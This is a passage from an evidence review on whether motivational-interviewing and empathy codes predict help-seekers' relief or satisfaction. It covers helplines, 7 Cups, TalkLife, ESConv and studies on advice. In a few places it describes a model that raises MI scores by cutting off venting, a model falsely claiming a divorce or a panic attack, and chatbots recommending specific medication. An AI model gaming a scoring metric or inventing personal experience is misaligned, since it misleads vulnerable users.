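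Participants had an average of fewer than 1.5 coded calls each, and different counsellors made the calls to the same person. The researchers averaged each participant's scores, apparently without regard to topic, so some of the scores compared with vegetable intake may come from calls about exercise. This noise could have hidden real relationships, so the study cannot show that the codes are useless. But a developer could not have known in advance that one MITI score would be associated with eating more fruit and another with eating fewer vegetables.

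### Helplines, where the outcome is distress

Someone who contacts a helpline in despair may have no habit to change, and benefit there usually means feeling less distressed by the end. The review *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* found nine studies of telephone lifelines. All nine reported less suicidal distress after calls, although they measured it in very different ways. An improvement after a call does not show which of the helper's behaviours, if any, caused it.

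*Talk Time Differences Between Interregional and Intraregional Calls to a Crisis Helpline* notes that some researchers have listened in on calls to find out which helper behaviours and styles go with good outcomes. But in most helpline research, an observer rather than the caller also judges the outcome.

*Machine Learning Approach to Identifying Empathy Using the Vocals* (Sanjeewa, Iyer and colleagues, 2025) analysed 57 calls to an Australian suicide helpline. Two annotators with long experience of helpline counselling both rated the counsellor's empathy on three scales and estimated the caller's distress at the start and end of the call. Higher empathy was associated with lower distress at the end on two of the scales (correlations of −0.41 and −0.44). The correlation for the third scale, empathic listening, was −0.23 and not significant. Distress at the start was unrelated to empathy on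 any scale, so counsellors did not simply seem more empathic with callers who were calmer to begin with.

These correlations are larger than any between skill and outcome in the MI meta-analysis, but the callers themselves gave no ratings. An annotator who hears a warm counsellor may assume that the caller feels better, and one who hears the caller calm down may credit the counsellor. Sanjeewa and colleagues also state that they used only recordings of the counsellors' voices, so it is unclear how much of the callers' speech the annotators could use.

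In *Can Outcomes of a Chat-Based Suicide Prevention Helpline Be Improved* (Janssen, van Raak and colleagues, 2022), visitors to a Dutch chat service rated nine statements, such as "I feel hopeless", from 1 to 7 before and after the chat. In the first phase, counsellors used the service's usual method, which has five stages, from building rapport to closing the conversation. The same counsellors then attended about seven hours of workshops on motivational interviewing (MI), with optional coaching afterwards, and used MI in the second phase. The analysis covered 756 visitors and 55 counsellors.

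The training succeeded as measured by the codes. In the MI chats, 93% of the counsellors' responses were MI-consistent, 61% of their questions were open and 90% of their reflections were complex. Only the reflection-to-question ratio, at 0.47, was below the usual thresholds. Visitors improved on all nine statements under both methods, but MI had no significant advantage on any of them. The urge to kill oneself fell by about 1.5 points with the usual method and by an estimated 0.03 points less with MI. The confidence interval rules out an advantage for MI of more than about a quarter of a point.

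Janssen and colleagues think the counsellors used the right techniques but did not bring out much change talk. Change talk made up 40% of the visitors' statements for and against change in their results table, or 48% in their discussion, compared with a benchmark of 78% from earlier research. They point out that MITI would not have detected this. Their explanation is consistent with MI theory, but in giving it they accept that high scores for the counsellors' technique did not bring any extra relief.

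The trial provides only limited evidence about the codes. Janssen and colleagues did not assign visitors at random, and many visitors never filled in the second questionnaire. They also coded only the MI chats, so they could not compare coded skills between the two methods. If counsellors already asked open questions and reflected under the usual method, the training may have changed little, and we would expect similar outcomes. Janssen and colleagues cite a 2013 randomised trial by Gould and colleagues in which a different kind of training did help. Callers improved more when telephone counsellors had learned a method designed specifically for suicide intervention.

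### How far does the evidence carry over to grief, loneliness or panic?

The MI evidence applies most directly when distress keeps someone from doing something, such as taking the bus after a panic attack or answering friends when lonely. A coder can identify which of the client's statements favour changing that behaviour, and a researcher can check later whether the client changed it. But the expected link between the counsellor's skill and that change is tiny, and changing a behaviour is a different benefit from feeling less distressed straight away.

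Grief often has no such target. A MISC coder would have to class "I can't believe he's gone" as neutral because it is neither for nor against a change. Apodaca and colleagues treat neutral statements as a drift away from the topic, but for a bereaved person such a remark may be on topic. They also left supportive remarks out of the analysis because their coders agreed too poorly on that code, so the study provides no evidence about the counsellor behaviour closest to comfort.

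When researchers set a target, how a statement is classified can depend on which target they choose. Janssen and colleagues observe that a suicidal visitor's account of their problems tends to count as sustain talk if the goal is to stay alive, but might count as change talk if the goal is to seek help. They recommend keeping the opening phase of the chat short because it produces so much sustain talk, although they also describe it as the time when visitors vent their emotions. A model that learned to shorten this phase might improve its MI scores by cutting off the venting that visitors came to do.

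People who write to a support service have chosen to ask for help, whereas three-quarters of the samples in the meta-analysis consisted of people who were not seeking treatment. Magill and colleagues found that the share of change talk predicted outcome about equally well in people who were and were not seeking treatment, but the comparison included only about four samples of treatment seekers.

Empathy and Partnership, which need no target behaviour, are the codes most likely to carry over. The case for Empathy rests on the psychotherapy research described earlier, since the MI trials found no significant link. Neither body of research gives much support to reflection counts and ratios. To test the codes directly for distress, a study would correlate each chat's codes with the change in the visitor's own ratings. Janssen and colleagues collected both for their MI chats, but they report only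 how the two methods compared.

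## Do people in online support chats rate coded skills highly?

Some peer-support platforms ask help-seekers to rate a chat when it ends. Researchers can then compare these ratings with the techniques used in the chat. In the largest such comparison, satisfied help-seekers had received slightly more affirmations and reflections, but most of the other coded skills had no detectable link with satisfaction.

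### 63,012 rated chats on 7 Cups

On the 7 Cups platform, people in distress (members) chat anonymously with volunteers (listeners), who receive 30 to 60 minutes of training and must pass an exam. After a chat, the member can rate it from 1 (worst) to 5 (excellent). Shah, Holt and colleagues used these ratings in *Modeling Motivational Interviewing Strategies On An Online Peer-to-Peer Counseling Platform* to find out which MI techniques are associated with satisfied members.

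They first coded 14,797 listener messages from 734 chats. Thirteen of their 17 codes came from MI manuals, and they added Support, Chit-Chat, Inappropriate and Other. Three annotators labelled the first chats independently and discussed their disagreements until agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) reached about 0.7 for most codes. They then labelled separately, and for some codes they checked labels that a classifier had proposed.

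The researchers then trained a separate classifier for each code. They evaluated the classifiers with the F1 score, which is high only if a classifier finds most of the true cases and raises few false alarms. When the classifiers also received the preceding message as input, the average F1 was 0.725, ranging from 0.94 for open questions to 0.50 for seeking collaboration.

Finally, they ran the classifiers on 63,012 rated chats from 2020, containing 5.6 million messages. They counted ratings of 4 or 5 as satisfactory (79% of chats) and ratings of 1 to 3 as unsatisfactory (21%). They then used logistic regression to estimate how the odds of a satisfactory rating changed with each additional use of a technique, adjusting for the member's age, the listener's age and the average rating the member had previously given.

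The table shows the main results. An odds ratio above 1 means that chats with more of the technique were more often satisfactory.

| Code | Category in the study | Annotator agreement (alpha) | Odds ratio per extra use | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emphasizing Autonomy | MI-consistent | 0.67 | 1.081 | No |
| Affirm | MI-consistent | 0.66 | 1.037 | Yes |
| Reflection | MI-consistent | 0.59 | 1.035 | Yes |
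| Persuade with Permission | MI-consistent | 0.42 | 1.019 | Yes |
| Closed Question | MI-consistent | 0.87 | 1.012 | No |
| Open Question | MI-consistent | 0.95 | 1.000 | No |
| Seeking Collaboration | MI-consistent | 0.66 | 0.999 | No |
| Direct | MI-inconsistent | 0.67 | 1.019 | No |
| Inappropriate | MI-inconsistent | 1.00 | 0.917 | Yes |
| Support | Other | 0.84 | 1.013 | No |
| Personal Disclosure | Other | 0.66 | 1.001 | No |
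| Giving Information | Other | 1.00 | 0.975 | No |

### How much difference do ten more reflections make?

For a chat with the average 79% chance of a satisfactory rating, ten additional reflections correspond to a chance of about 84%. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, so the average chat has odds of 0.79 / 0.21, or about 3.76. Each additional reflection multiplies the odds by 1.035, so ten multiply them by 1.035¹⁰, or about 1.41. The new odds are about 5.30, which is a probability of 5.30 / 6.30, or 0.84.

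Ten more reflections are therefore associated with a gain of about five percentage points, but ten is a large increase. The chats averaged 89 messages, and 11% of the annotated listener messages were reflections. If listeners wrote half of the messages, a typical chat contained about five reflections, so adding ten would triple the number.

The member's rating habits mattered far more. Each extra point in a member's past average rating multiplied the odds by 1.685, about as much as 15 more reflections would.

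The true links may be stronger than these figures, because errors in automatic labelling usually weaken an association. For example, a single inappropriate message lowers the estimated chance of satisfaction only from 79% to about 77.5%, which seems a very small drop for a category that includes sexual remarks. But the data don't show how much stronger the link with reflections would be with perfect labels.

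### Do MI-adherent techniques succeed?

Shah and colleagues conclude that MI-consistent techniques are more successful in predicting satisfaction, but only three of the seven techniques in that category were significantly linked to it. The result for open questions, an odds ratio of exactly 1, weakens their conclusion most. Unreliable labels are unlikely to explain this result, because open questions were the most common code in the annotated data, the annotators agreed on them almost perfectly, and the classifier recognised them better than any other technique.

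The null results for seeking collaboration and emphasizing autonomy are less informative. The classifier for seeking collaboration was poor, so its errors could easily have hidden a real link. Emphasizing autonomy had the highest odds ratio, but it was rare, with only 120 annotated examples, and the estimate narrowly missed significance.

The conclusion also depends on which techniques count as MI-consistent. MITI 4.2.1 has only three MI-adherent codes, and of these only Affirm was significant. In *Automated Behavioral Coding to Enhance the Effectiveness of Motivational Interviewing*, Pellemans, Salmi and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers on the MI chats from the Dutch suicide helpline trial. They treat closed questions as incongruent with MI and supportive remarks as congruent, whereas the 7 Cups researchers counted closed questions as MI-consistent and supportive remarks as neither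 consistent nor inconsistent.

The evidence that members dislike MI-inconsistent behaviour is weaker still. The only code with a significant negative association was Inappropriate, which the researchers created for abuse, excessive swearing and requests for unnecessary personal information. Their example is a listener asking what the member is wearing, and the words most typical of the category include "kiss" and "wet". Members would object to such messages whether or not MI theory was correct. The researchers dropped Confront and Warn, which come from the MI manuals, because each appeared fewer than 50 times in the annotated messages. That left Direct, the code for orders and commands, as the only traditional MI-inconsistent behaviour in the model. Its odds ratio was 1.019, identical to that of Persuade with Permission, but was not significant, probably because orders were much rarer and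 the classifier often missed or mislabelled them. The results therefore do not show that members prefer persuasion with permission to orders.

The researchers aimed for agreement of 0.7, but all three techniques with significant positive links fell short, and Persuade reached only 0.42. Some of the published examples of reflections would also puzzle a MITI coder. One tells the member that everyone is different, that some people make friends quickly and that adjusting takes time, which looks more like information or reassurance. The researchers disguised the examples by translating them into another language and back, which may have made them less clear. Poor agreement usually weakens a link rather than creating one. But if annotators used these labels loosely, the classifiers may have learned to recognise any thoughtful message about the member's problem. The most typical words for Reflection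 and Persuade overlap heavily, and listeners who did more of one also tended to do more of the other.

### Which chats get rated, and how long they last

Rating a chat is optional on 7 Cups, and a disappointed member may close the window without doing it. Shah and colleagues suggest that the average rating of 4.14 may be high because satisfied members are more likely to leave a rating. If members who don't rate their chats react differently to reflections or questions, the analysis cannot show it.

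Conversation length is also a problem, as in the meta-analysis of MI sessions, because the model uses counts of each technique. Members who like a listener probably stay longer, which would raise the number of reflections in satisfactory chats even if reflections had no effect on satisfaction. The published list of controls does not include length.

The result still has some value, because the model includes the counts of all the techniques together and so adjusts for length to some extent. If length were the whole explanation, open questions should have shown a positive link too. But the techniques do not occur evenly through a chat. A listener can ask an opening question before the member has said anything, but can reflect only what the member has already said. A high number of reflections may therefore mean only that the member opened up, and members who open up may be more satisfied for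 other reasons. Analysing the share of each listener's messages that are reflections would be a useful check.

### Treating five-star chats as examples to copy

Hsu, Shah and colleagues (2025) used 7 Cups ratings in the opposite direction. Their paper, *Helping the Helper*, describes CARE, a tool with which volunteer listeners practise. During a practice chat, CARE predicts which techniques would suit the listener's next message and suggests up to three replies, which the listener can edit or ignore.

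The researchers needed training examples of the right technique at the right moment. Confidentiality prevented them from giving the chats to crowdworkers, and they judged that expert labelling would take too much effort. They therefore assumed that if a member had given a chat five stars, the techniques the listener used in it were appropriate, which they call a "strong assumption". They collected every five-star chat from January 2021, about 20.4 million messages, and labelled the techniques with the classifiers from the earlier 7 Cups study. They then trained one set of models to predict a listener's next technique from the last five messages, and another model to write a reply using a chosen technique.

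The earlier study tested whether coded techniques go with high ratings, whereas Hsu and colleagues treat a high rating as proof that the techniques were right. One advantage is that help-seekers, not experts, decide which chats are good. But the rating covers the whole chat, and the method applies it to every message the listener sent. A member may give five stars to a listener who was kind for an hour and asked one clumsy question, and CARE would learn from that question too.

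CARE also has no poorly rated chats to compare with. A model trained only on five-star chats learns what listeners commonly do in them, and much of that may be equally common in badly rated chats. For example, open questions made up 17% of the annotated listener messages, so the model will suggest them often, even though their odds ratio of 1 implies that asking more of them made no difference to satisfaction. Generous raters also supply a disproportionate share of the five-star chats, because a member's past ratings strongly predict the next one.

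Hsu and colleagues reduced the risk by keeping only eight techniques, filtering out inappropriate suggestions and intending CARE for practice sessions away from real members. Fifteen peer counsellors tried the tool while researchers played the person in distress. The trial could therefore show what counsellors thought of the suggestions, but no help-seeker received or rated them.

### Scores given during the conversation

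A rating after every few messages can show more precisely what a help-seeker liked. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Emotional Support Dialog Systems*, collected such ratings for ESConv, a dataset developers often use to train support chatbots. Crowdworkers played both roles, but about three-quarters of the conversations concerned a problem the help-seeker had at the time. Supporters first had to pass a training course, and only 425 of 5,449 applicants did.

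The course taught eight strategies, including questions, restatements, reflections of feelings, reassurance, suggestions and self-disclosure. They were based on a theory of helping skills other than MI. Supporters chose a strategy before writing each message, so the labels record what they intended, although reviewers later corrected some of them. After every two messages from the supporter, the help-seeker rated the messages' helpfulness from one to five stars.

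The ratings were very favourable. Of the 6,213 scores, 51% were five stars, 30% were four and only 4% were one or two. But Liu and colleagues used help-seekers' opinions to decide which conversations to keep. Their criteria included how well the help-seeker felt understood, how relevant the messages were and whether the help-seeker's negative emotion had eased by at least one point on a five-point scale. They present the fall in that emotion's average intensity, from 4.04 to 2.14, as evidence of effective support, but some fall was almost inevitable because they had selected for it.

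Scores also rose during the conversation, from an average of 4.03 in the first third to 4.30 in the second and 4.44 in the last. Supporters mostly asked questions early on and made more suggestions later, so the rise could mean that people prefer suggestions to questions. But scores could also have risen because the supporter had learned more about the problem, the help-seeker had had time to calm down, and the two had got used to each other.

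Liu and colleagues do not report average scores for each strategy. Their data would allow a fairer test than the 7 Cups ratings, because a researcher could compare different strategies at the same stage of similar conversations. Developers have instead used the scores for training. *FADO* (2022), for example, presents a reply-writing system that uses both help-seekers' ratings and emotion scores calculated by another model.

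One experiment by Liu and colleagues comes closer to showing cause and effect. They trained a small language model to choose a strategy and then write a message that followed it. Crowdworkers each chatted with two versions of the model, in random order, and said which one's support they preferred. Each row of the table shows 100 comparisons, and where the numbers add up to less than 100, the rest were ties.

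| The strategy-choosing model against | Preferred the strategy-choosing model | Preferred the other model |
|---|---|---|
| The same model trained without strategy labels | 51 | 34 |
| The same model using randomly chosen strategies | 56 | 36 |

The first difference missed the usual threshold for significance and the second passed it. The second is also more informative, because the random model used each strategy about as often as human supporters do. The model that chose its strategies was similar, so the two differed mainly in when they used each strategy. Participants evidently cared about timing, which a count of reflections or a ratio of reflections to questions does not measure. However, the participants were paid volunteers and the model was a small one from 2021, so the result shows only that timing can matter and gives little indication of how much it matters with today's far more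 fluent models.

### Likes, replies and follows on TalkLife

People also show what they think of a reply by what they do next. Sharma, Miner and colleagues (2020), in *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support*, examined such reactions on TalkLife, a peer-support network where people post about their difficulties and others respond. They developed a coding scheme called EPITOME, which rates three ways of expressing empathy as absent, weak or strong:

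- **Emotional reactions** express the supporter's own warmth or concern, as in "I feel really sad for you". MITI 4.2.1 leaves most such remarks uncoded.
- **Interpretations** convey an understanding of the other person's feelings or experience. They resemble MI reflections, but they also include accounts of similar experiences.
- **Explorations** ask about feelings or experiences that the person has not mentioned. They are the nearest equivalent of MI questions.

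A reply that only gives advice or facts scores zero on all three. Eight trained crowdworkers coded about 10,000 replies, with an average kappa of 0.69. The researchers trained classifiers on these codes, then applied the classifiers to 235,000 TalkLife exchanges about mental health.

People who had asked for support gave strongly empathic replies 45% more likes than replies with no empathy. Strong explorations were an exception, receiving 44% fewer likes than replies without exploration, but 47% more responses. People were 79% more likely to follow a supporter within 24 hours of receiving a reply with at least some empathy.

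The results for explorations depend heavily on the measure. A question invites an answer, so more replies do not mean that people preferred it, and a like would be an odd response to being asked "Are you feeling alone right now?" A model trained to get likes would learn to stop asking questions, whereas one trained to get replies would learn to ask more. These figures do not show whether people found the questions helpful. In the 7 Cups data, open questions had no link with satisfaction at the end of a chat.

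The evidence on emotional reactions favours simple sympathy more than the 7 Cups result, where supportive messages had no significant link with ratings. The two measures could easily differ, because people may like a single kind message as soon as they read it, whereas a rating covers the whole of a long chat.

These percentages are relative, so a 45% increase could be a small difference if most replies receive few likes. The comparisons are also observational, and a sympathetic post may both attract warmer replies and come from a more grateful author. Sharma and colleagues caution that the empathy a reply expresses may differ from the empathy the recipient perceives. They did not ask recipients for ratings because doing so is difficult and carries ethical risks in a sensitive setting. They argue that expressed empathy is a credible substitute, citing its link with outcomes in psychotherapy,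 but that link does not show that the recipient of a particular reply felt understood.

In a small demonstration, three people used automatic feedback to rewrite replies, and the replies' average empathy score rose from 0.8 to 3.0 out of 6. One person expanded a bare suggestion to try meditation into a message that mentioned a similar struggle, expressed sympathy and then made the same suggestion. Higher scores are evidently easy to produce. Asking people who had sought support to compare the two versions would show whether they also preferred the second.

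### What volunteers learn from experience

Volunteers pick up only some coded skills with experience. If these skills reliably pleased help-seekers, volunteers might be expected to learn them from the reactions they get. On 7 Cups, listeners who had been active for at least a year used more affirmations and open questions as they gained experience, but fewer reflections. On TalkLife, supporters' emotional reactions fell by 36% over three years, while their interpretations and explorations barely changed. Both groups of researchers conclude that volunteers need better training.

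That may be true, but volunteers could also be growing tired, or the reactions to each message could be too faint to learn from. The quality of the messages also matters. In a sample of reflections that Shah and colleagues read, new listeners often repeated what the member had said, while experienced ones more often named an unstated feeling or offered a comparison. A listener who gives one perceptive reflection instead of several repetitive ones may be improving even though the count falls.

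### Qualities the codes may miss

Interviews suggest some reasons why the number of coded techniques predicts satisfaction so poorly. *Experiences and Perceptions of Crisis Text Services* reports what young adults with suicidal thoughts said about services they had used. They valued texting as a way to communicate but disliked generic and impersonal exchanges. Bad experiences usually involved a counsellor whose messages felt robotic or poorly suited to the person. A stock reflection can feel this way, but it adds as much to a reflection count as one that fits. MITI's global Empathy rating could capture the difference, but the 7 Cups researchers did not rate whole chats.

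Genuineness may be another such quality. Shah and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which users of 7 Cups considered its volunteers more genuine than professional therapists, and their support about as effective. The respondents used the service, so they may have viewed it more favourably than people who tried it once and left. Ordinary talk could still be part of the appeal. *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (2026) notes that self-disclosure and small talk are common in peer support, although professional norms discourage them. On 7 Cups, neither was significantly linked to satisfaction, so the ratings don't support banning them from a support chat or encouraging more of them.

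Researchers can also try to predict satisfaction without expert codes. Hornstein, Lueken and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Satisfaction With Chat-Counseling at a 24/7 Chat Hotline for the Youth*, trained classifiers on the text of 2,609 young people's consultations with krisenchat, a German crisis service, and on their feedback. If researchers coded these chats, they could test whether the codes improve on predictions from the text alone. The sample would still include only people who chose to give feedback, and a classifier that predicts satisfaction well may not show which messages made people satisfied.

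## Do help-seekers want the advice that the codes penalise?

MITI coders count unrequested advice against a counsellor, but some people write about a problem because they want to know what to do. Expert codes and help-seekers' wishes are therefore most likely to conflict over advice. How much they conflict depends on what counts as a request and whether people mind unrequested advice.

### The permission rule and the reason for it

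The MITI 4.2.1 manual (CASAA, 2015) lists three ways a counsellor can have permission to advise. The client may ask directly what to do, the counsellor may ask whether the client would like a suggestion, or the counsellor may word the advice so that the client is free to ignore it. Permission can come before, during or shortly after the advice. In all three cases the coder records the neutral code Persuade with Permission instead of the MI-non-adherent Persuade.

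Small differences in wording can therefore change the code. In one of the manual's examples, telling a client that cardiac rehabilitation is the best choice for most people in their situation counts as giving information, but telling them it is the best choice for "you" counts as persuading. If the clinician then asks what the client thinks of the option, the code becomes Persuade with Permission, and the question also receives an MI-adherent code for seeking collaboration.

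The rule makes most sense for people who have not asked to change. *Motivational Interviewing in Health Care Resource Book* observes that patients whose health would benefit from a change in behaviour are usually not asking for help with it. Many of them see reasons both for and against changing. If a nurse argues for giving up smoking, the patient tends to reply with reasons for carrying on, and MI theory predicts that voicing those reasons strengthens them. Counsellors call this pushback "resistance".

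According to CASAA's account of early MI research, clients' resistance predicted a lack of behaviour change. However, a client who doesn't intend to change will probably both resist and stay the same, whatever the counsellor does. The link Magill and colleagues found between MI-inconsistent behaviour and sustain talk was also weak. The argument is weaker still for people who seek help, because they may have no resistance to provoke.

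### One forum post, coded both ways

Suppose a man writes on a support forum: "My girlfriend moved out in June. I still cook for two and throw half of it away, and I sleep on the sofa because the bed feels too big. How do people get through this?" The table shows an invented reply from a peer and the MITI 4.2.1 codes it would receive, which depend on whether the coder treats the post as a request for advice.

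| Peer's words | Post counts as a request | Post does not count as a request |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking every night when you feel this low takes real effort. | Affirm | Affirm |
| After my divorce I slept on the sofa for two months. | No code | No code |
| A smaller bed helped me, and you should buy one too. | Persuade with Permission | Persuade |
| **MI-non-adherent total** | 0 | 1 |

The choice would matter even more under MITI 3.1.1. If the coder counts the divorce story as neither adherent nor non-adherent, the share of MI-adherent behaviour is 100% when the coder sees a request for advice and 50% when the coder doesn't. The same reply would therefore either reach competency or fall far below beginning proficiency.

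Both readings are reasonable. The man ended with a question, chose a place where strangers answer questions, and can ignore any reply without offending anyone. But he asked how people get through a separation, not what he should do, and the question may simply express despair. The manual requires a client to ask "directly" for the counsellor's opinion.

The annotators Welivita and Pu hired mostly took the strict view, so a model trained on their labels would learn to treat most advice given in reply to a posted question as a fault. Adding a softening phrase would remove the fault, as in the rephrased replies described earlier, but would not show whether the man wanted advice.

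### How much direction do laypeople and professionals want?

*Psychotherapy Preferences of Laypersons and Mental Health Professionals* (Cooper, Norcross and colleagues, 2019) surveyed three groups about how they would like a therapist to work with them. The first was 615 mental health professionals, mostly British counsellors and psychotherapists, of whom 71% had qualified and the rest were in training. The second was a convenience sample of 228 laypeople, recruited through social media, therapy websites, universities and professional contacts. The third was 1,305 laypeople chosen to resemble the British and American populations in age, sex and ethnicity.

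The professionals described what they would want from therapy as patients. Everyone completed an 18-item questionnaire. Each item presents two opposite options and is scored from −3 (a strong preference for one) to +3 (a strong preference for the other), with 0 meaning no preference. Five items measure how directive people want the therapist to be, including whether the therapist should focus on specific goals, give structure, teach skills and take the lead. The total for these items can run from −15, for a client who wants to lead, to +15, for one who wants the therapist to lead. Another scale measures how emotionally intense people want the sessions to be.

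The effect sizes in the table are Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of scores within the groups. By convention, a value of 0.8 or more is large.

| | Professionals | Laypeople, convenience sample | Laypeople, representative sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average directiveness score | −1.83 | 4.54 | 6.01 |
| Difference from professionals (g) | – | 0.92 | 1.43 |
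| Strongly want the therapist to direct | 10% | 39% | 40% |
| Strongly want to direct the therapy themselves | 45% | 17% | 4% |
| Average emotional intensity score | 8.57 | 6.44 | 2.97 |
| Difference from professionals (g) | – | 0.49 | 1.33 |

If the scores roughly follow bell curves, the published averages and spreads imply that a randomly chosen member of the representative sample would want more direction than a randomly chosen professional about 83% of the time, compared with about 75% for the convenience sample.

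The directiveness scale was not very reliable in the representative sample. Its internal consistency, which reflects how strongly the items correlate with each other, was 0.54, while researchers usually look for at least 0.7. But the professionals scored lower than both lay samples on all five items, so the difference is unlikely to come from a badly constructed scale.

The survey is weaker evidence about experts' codes than these large effects suggest. Professionals who want to lead their own therapy may still think that a distressed stranger needs advice. Cooper and colleagues worry that therapists project their preferences onto clients, but acknowledge that they did not test this. About half of the representative sample had never had therapy, so they were imagining it, although they did not differ from those who had in how much direction they wanted.

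Wanting direction is also different from wanting advice without being asked for permission. Someone who hopes a therapist will teach skills and set goals would probably say yes if the therapist offered a suggestion. The survey therefore gives little reason to stop asking permission, but some reason to offer advice more often than professionals might want for themselves. Laypeople's wishes clearly match MI on confrontation. In the representative sample, preferring support to confrontation was the second strongest preference, after wanting to learn skills for dealing with problems.

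People may not benefit from getting the style they want. Cooper and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 51 studies in which clients did somewhat better (d = 0.28) and were less likely to drop out when therapists matched their preferences. That analysis covered several kinds of preference, including the type of treatment and the therapist's personal characteristics. *Activity Preferences in Psychotherapy* (Cooper, van Rijn and colleagues, 2021) looked specifically at working style among 470 clients of trainee therapists who practised five approaches. It found no evidence that clients did better when their therapist's approach matched the style they preferred.

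### What makes advice welcome?

*Advise with Permission?* (2017) tested the permission rule directly in two experiments. Some participants received advice after accepting an offer of it (permitted advice). Others received advice without being offered it first (volunteered advice) or after declining an offer (imposed advice).

In both experiments, participants rated imposed advice lowest and were least inclined to follow it. Permitted advice had a less consistent advantage over volunteered advice. In the first experiment, people were more willing to follow permitted advice only when the task was highly personal. In the second, whose participants were not students, this advantage was larger.

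These results partly support MITI. Asking before giving advice should help most with emotional problems, because they are highly personal. But MITI's Persuade code covers both advice that nobody asked for and advice that the person has just refused, and participants consistently objected only to the second. A developer who filters out everything with that code therefore removes well-meant suggestions along with advice that overrides a refusal.

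The second experiment also varied whether the adviser used the word "you", which earlier research had associated with criticism, and found no consistent effect. Help-seekers may therefore notice little difference between a remark about "most people" and one about "you", even though that difference can determine which MITI code the remark receives.

People may also reject unrequested advice for reasons unrelated to resistance. According to the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, employees tend to see unsolicited advice from colleagues as self-serving and so do not use it. Users may be less suspicious of a chatbot because it has no career to advance, or more suspicious if they think the company behind it wants to sell them something. We cannot determine which from experiments with human advisers.

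Permission may not be enough to make advice useful. *When Should Advice Be Given?* (Feng, 2014) argues that unless the helper first asks about the problem, even someone who has asked for advice will often get a suggestion that does not fit or that they have already tried. Feng proposes that helpers comfort the person, then explore the problem with them before giving advice.

Feng had 572 American and 540 Chinese students read an invented conversation in which a friend gave them advice about a failed exam or a badly paid job. Each student read one of eleven versions written for each problem. In six versions, the friend comforted the student, explored the problem and gave advice, each time in a different order. In the other five, the friend left out the comfort, the exploration or both. Students in both countries rated the advice higher and were more willing to follow it when it came after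 comfort and exploration. Comfort and exploration improved the Americans' ratings of the advice more than the Chinese students'.

MITI behaviour counts would not capture most of this. Version 4.2.1 does not code simple comfort or record the order of behaviours, so a friend who advised first and comforted last would get the same counts as one who did the reverse. The global ratings could reflect the difference, but only if the coder noticed it.

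But Feng's participants imagined the conversation. *Understanding advice in supportive interactions* criticises earlier research for asking people to judge messages written by researchers instead of studying what happens after real advice, and the same criticism applies to Feng's experiment. Feng also cites studies, including one by MacGeorge and colleagues, in which people's reactions to advice depended on how ready they were to receive it. Permission is an imperfect sign of readiness, since a person may politely agree to hear a suggestion they do not want.

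Evidence from actual therapy is mixed. Hill, Knox and Duan (2023), in *Advice, Suggestions, Recommendations*, reviewed seven studies with 327 clients. When clients watched a recording of their session and rated how helpful each moment had been, the results for advice were neutral. Results in later sessions were positive because clients had often acted on the recommendations. The immediate effects also depended on the quality of the working relationship and how much the client had been collaborating before the advice. If these findings hold more widely, a rating taken straight after a chat could undervalue advice that the person later uses, although people who act on advice don't necessarily benefit from it.

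### Advice in the form of a personal story

Peers often advise by describing what happened to them. Welivita and Pu added a label for self-disclosure because sharing lived experience is important and common in peer support. They also cite research in which peers showed more empathic concern because many had been through something similar.

MITI has no code for self-disclosure. Coders leave a personal story uncoded if the counsellor simply shares it, such as by mentioning having been exhausted by the same problem, but code it as Persuade if the counsellor uses it to urge a change. In the manual's example, a clinician describes getting a child to tidy his room by awarding a star for each clean day. CASAA codes this as Persuade if the clinician just tells the story, and as Persuade with Permission if the clinician first asks whether the parent wants to hear it.

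This rule fits the man on the forum poorly. He asked "How do people get through this?", which is more obviously a request for stories than for recommendations, so a peer who tells a story has answered him. Still, there is little evidence that such stories please help-seekers in general. On 7 Cups, personal disclosure had no detectable link with satisfaction, perhaps because the same label covers both a brief "me too" and a long account that turns the conversation towards the listener.

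A chatbot cannot honestly share lived experience, but a model trained on peers' replies may learn to claim that it has been through a divorce or a panic attack, because such statements are common in the data. It could instead report what other people have found helpful, which MITI would usually code as neutral information. Ratings of human peers cannot show whether help-seekers value such reports as much as a story from someone who has had the experience.

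### Why experts object to advice from chatbots

Some clinicians distrust advice even in ordinary therapy. *Psychotherapeutic Advice?* argues that patients have usually heard plenty of suggestions before they see a therapist, and that therapists may become too active in order to calm their own anxiety about being helpful. *Advice in psychotherapy* (2024) calls giving advice controversial and says that theorists debate whether it works but neglect its ethics.

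*Schema-Guided Response Generation using Multi-Frame Dialogue State for Motivational Interviewing Systems* (Zeng and Nakano, 2025) cites research in which language models acting as counsellors imposed solutions without asking for context and lectured their users. Zeng and Nakano also warn that people rely too much on AI recommendations, even incorrect ones. Their own system therefore asks more and directs less. They tested it with 192 people and report that its replies followed MI principles, but this result does not show whether those people wanted more suggestions.

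Advice can also be unsafe, even when the help-seeker has given permission for it. In Li and colleagues' CounselBench study, mental health professionals flagged 17% of human counsellors' answers, 14% of Llama 3.3's and 7% of GPT-4's for advice that only a licensed professional should give. GPT-4 occasionally recommended specific types of medication. If a user asks a chatbot which antidepressant to take and it names one, a MITI coder could record Persuade with Permission, but the answer could still be dangerous.

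The professionals also flagged suggestions of therapy techniques such as mindfulness and cognitive behavioural therapy, which they thought needed tailoring and supervision. This is harder to reconcile with what laypeople say they want, since their strongest preference in the representative survey was for learning skills. The professionals also disliked vague replies. Among the GPT-4 answers they rated poorly, the most common fault was unconstructive feedback, such as feedback that was unclear or offered nothing to act on. They flagged Llama 3.3 twice as often as GPT-4 but gave it the best overall ratings.

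Newer models may give clinical advice more often. Ten of the professionals wrote questions designed to elicit particular faults. GPT-5 suggested specific therapy techniques in 93% of its answers to the relevant questions, compared with 25% for GPT-4, and specific medication in 97%, compared with 32%. Another language model labelled the answers, and its labels matched a professional's on only 73% of those the professional checked, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap between the two models is large.

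### Venting and asking for help

The man on the forum may only want to say how bad he feels. If so, a few accurate reflections would suit him, but a suggestion about beds would not, even if phrased politely. If he wants to know how others coped, reflections would leave his question unanswered. His post is worded the same in both cases, so a coder who applies one rule consistently will give each reply the same codes regardless of what he wants.

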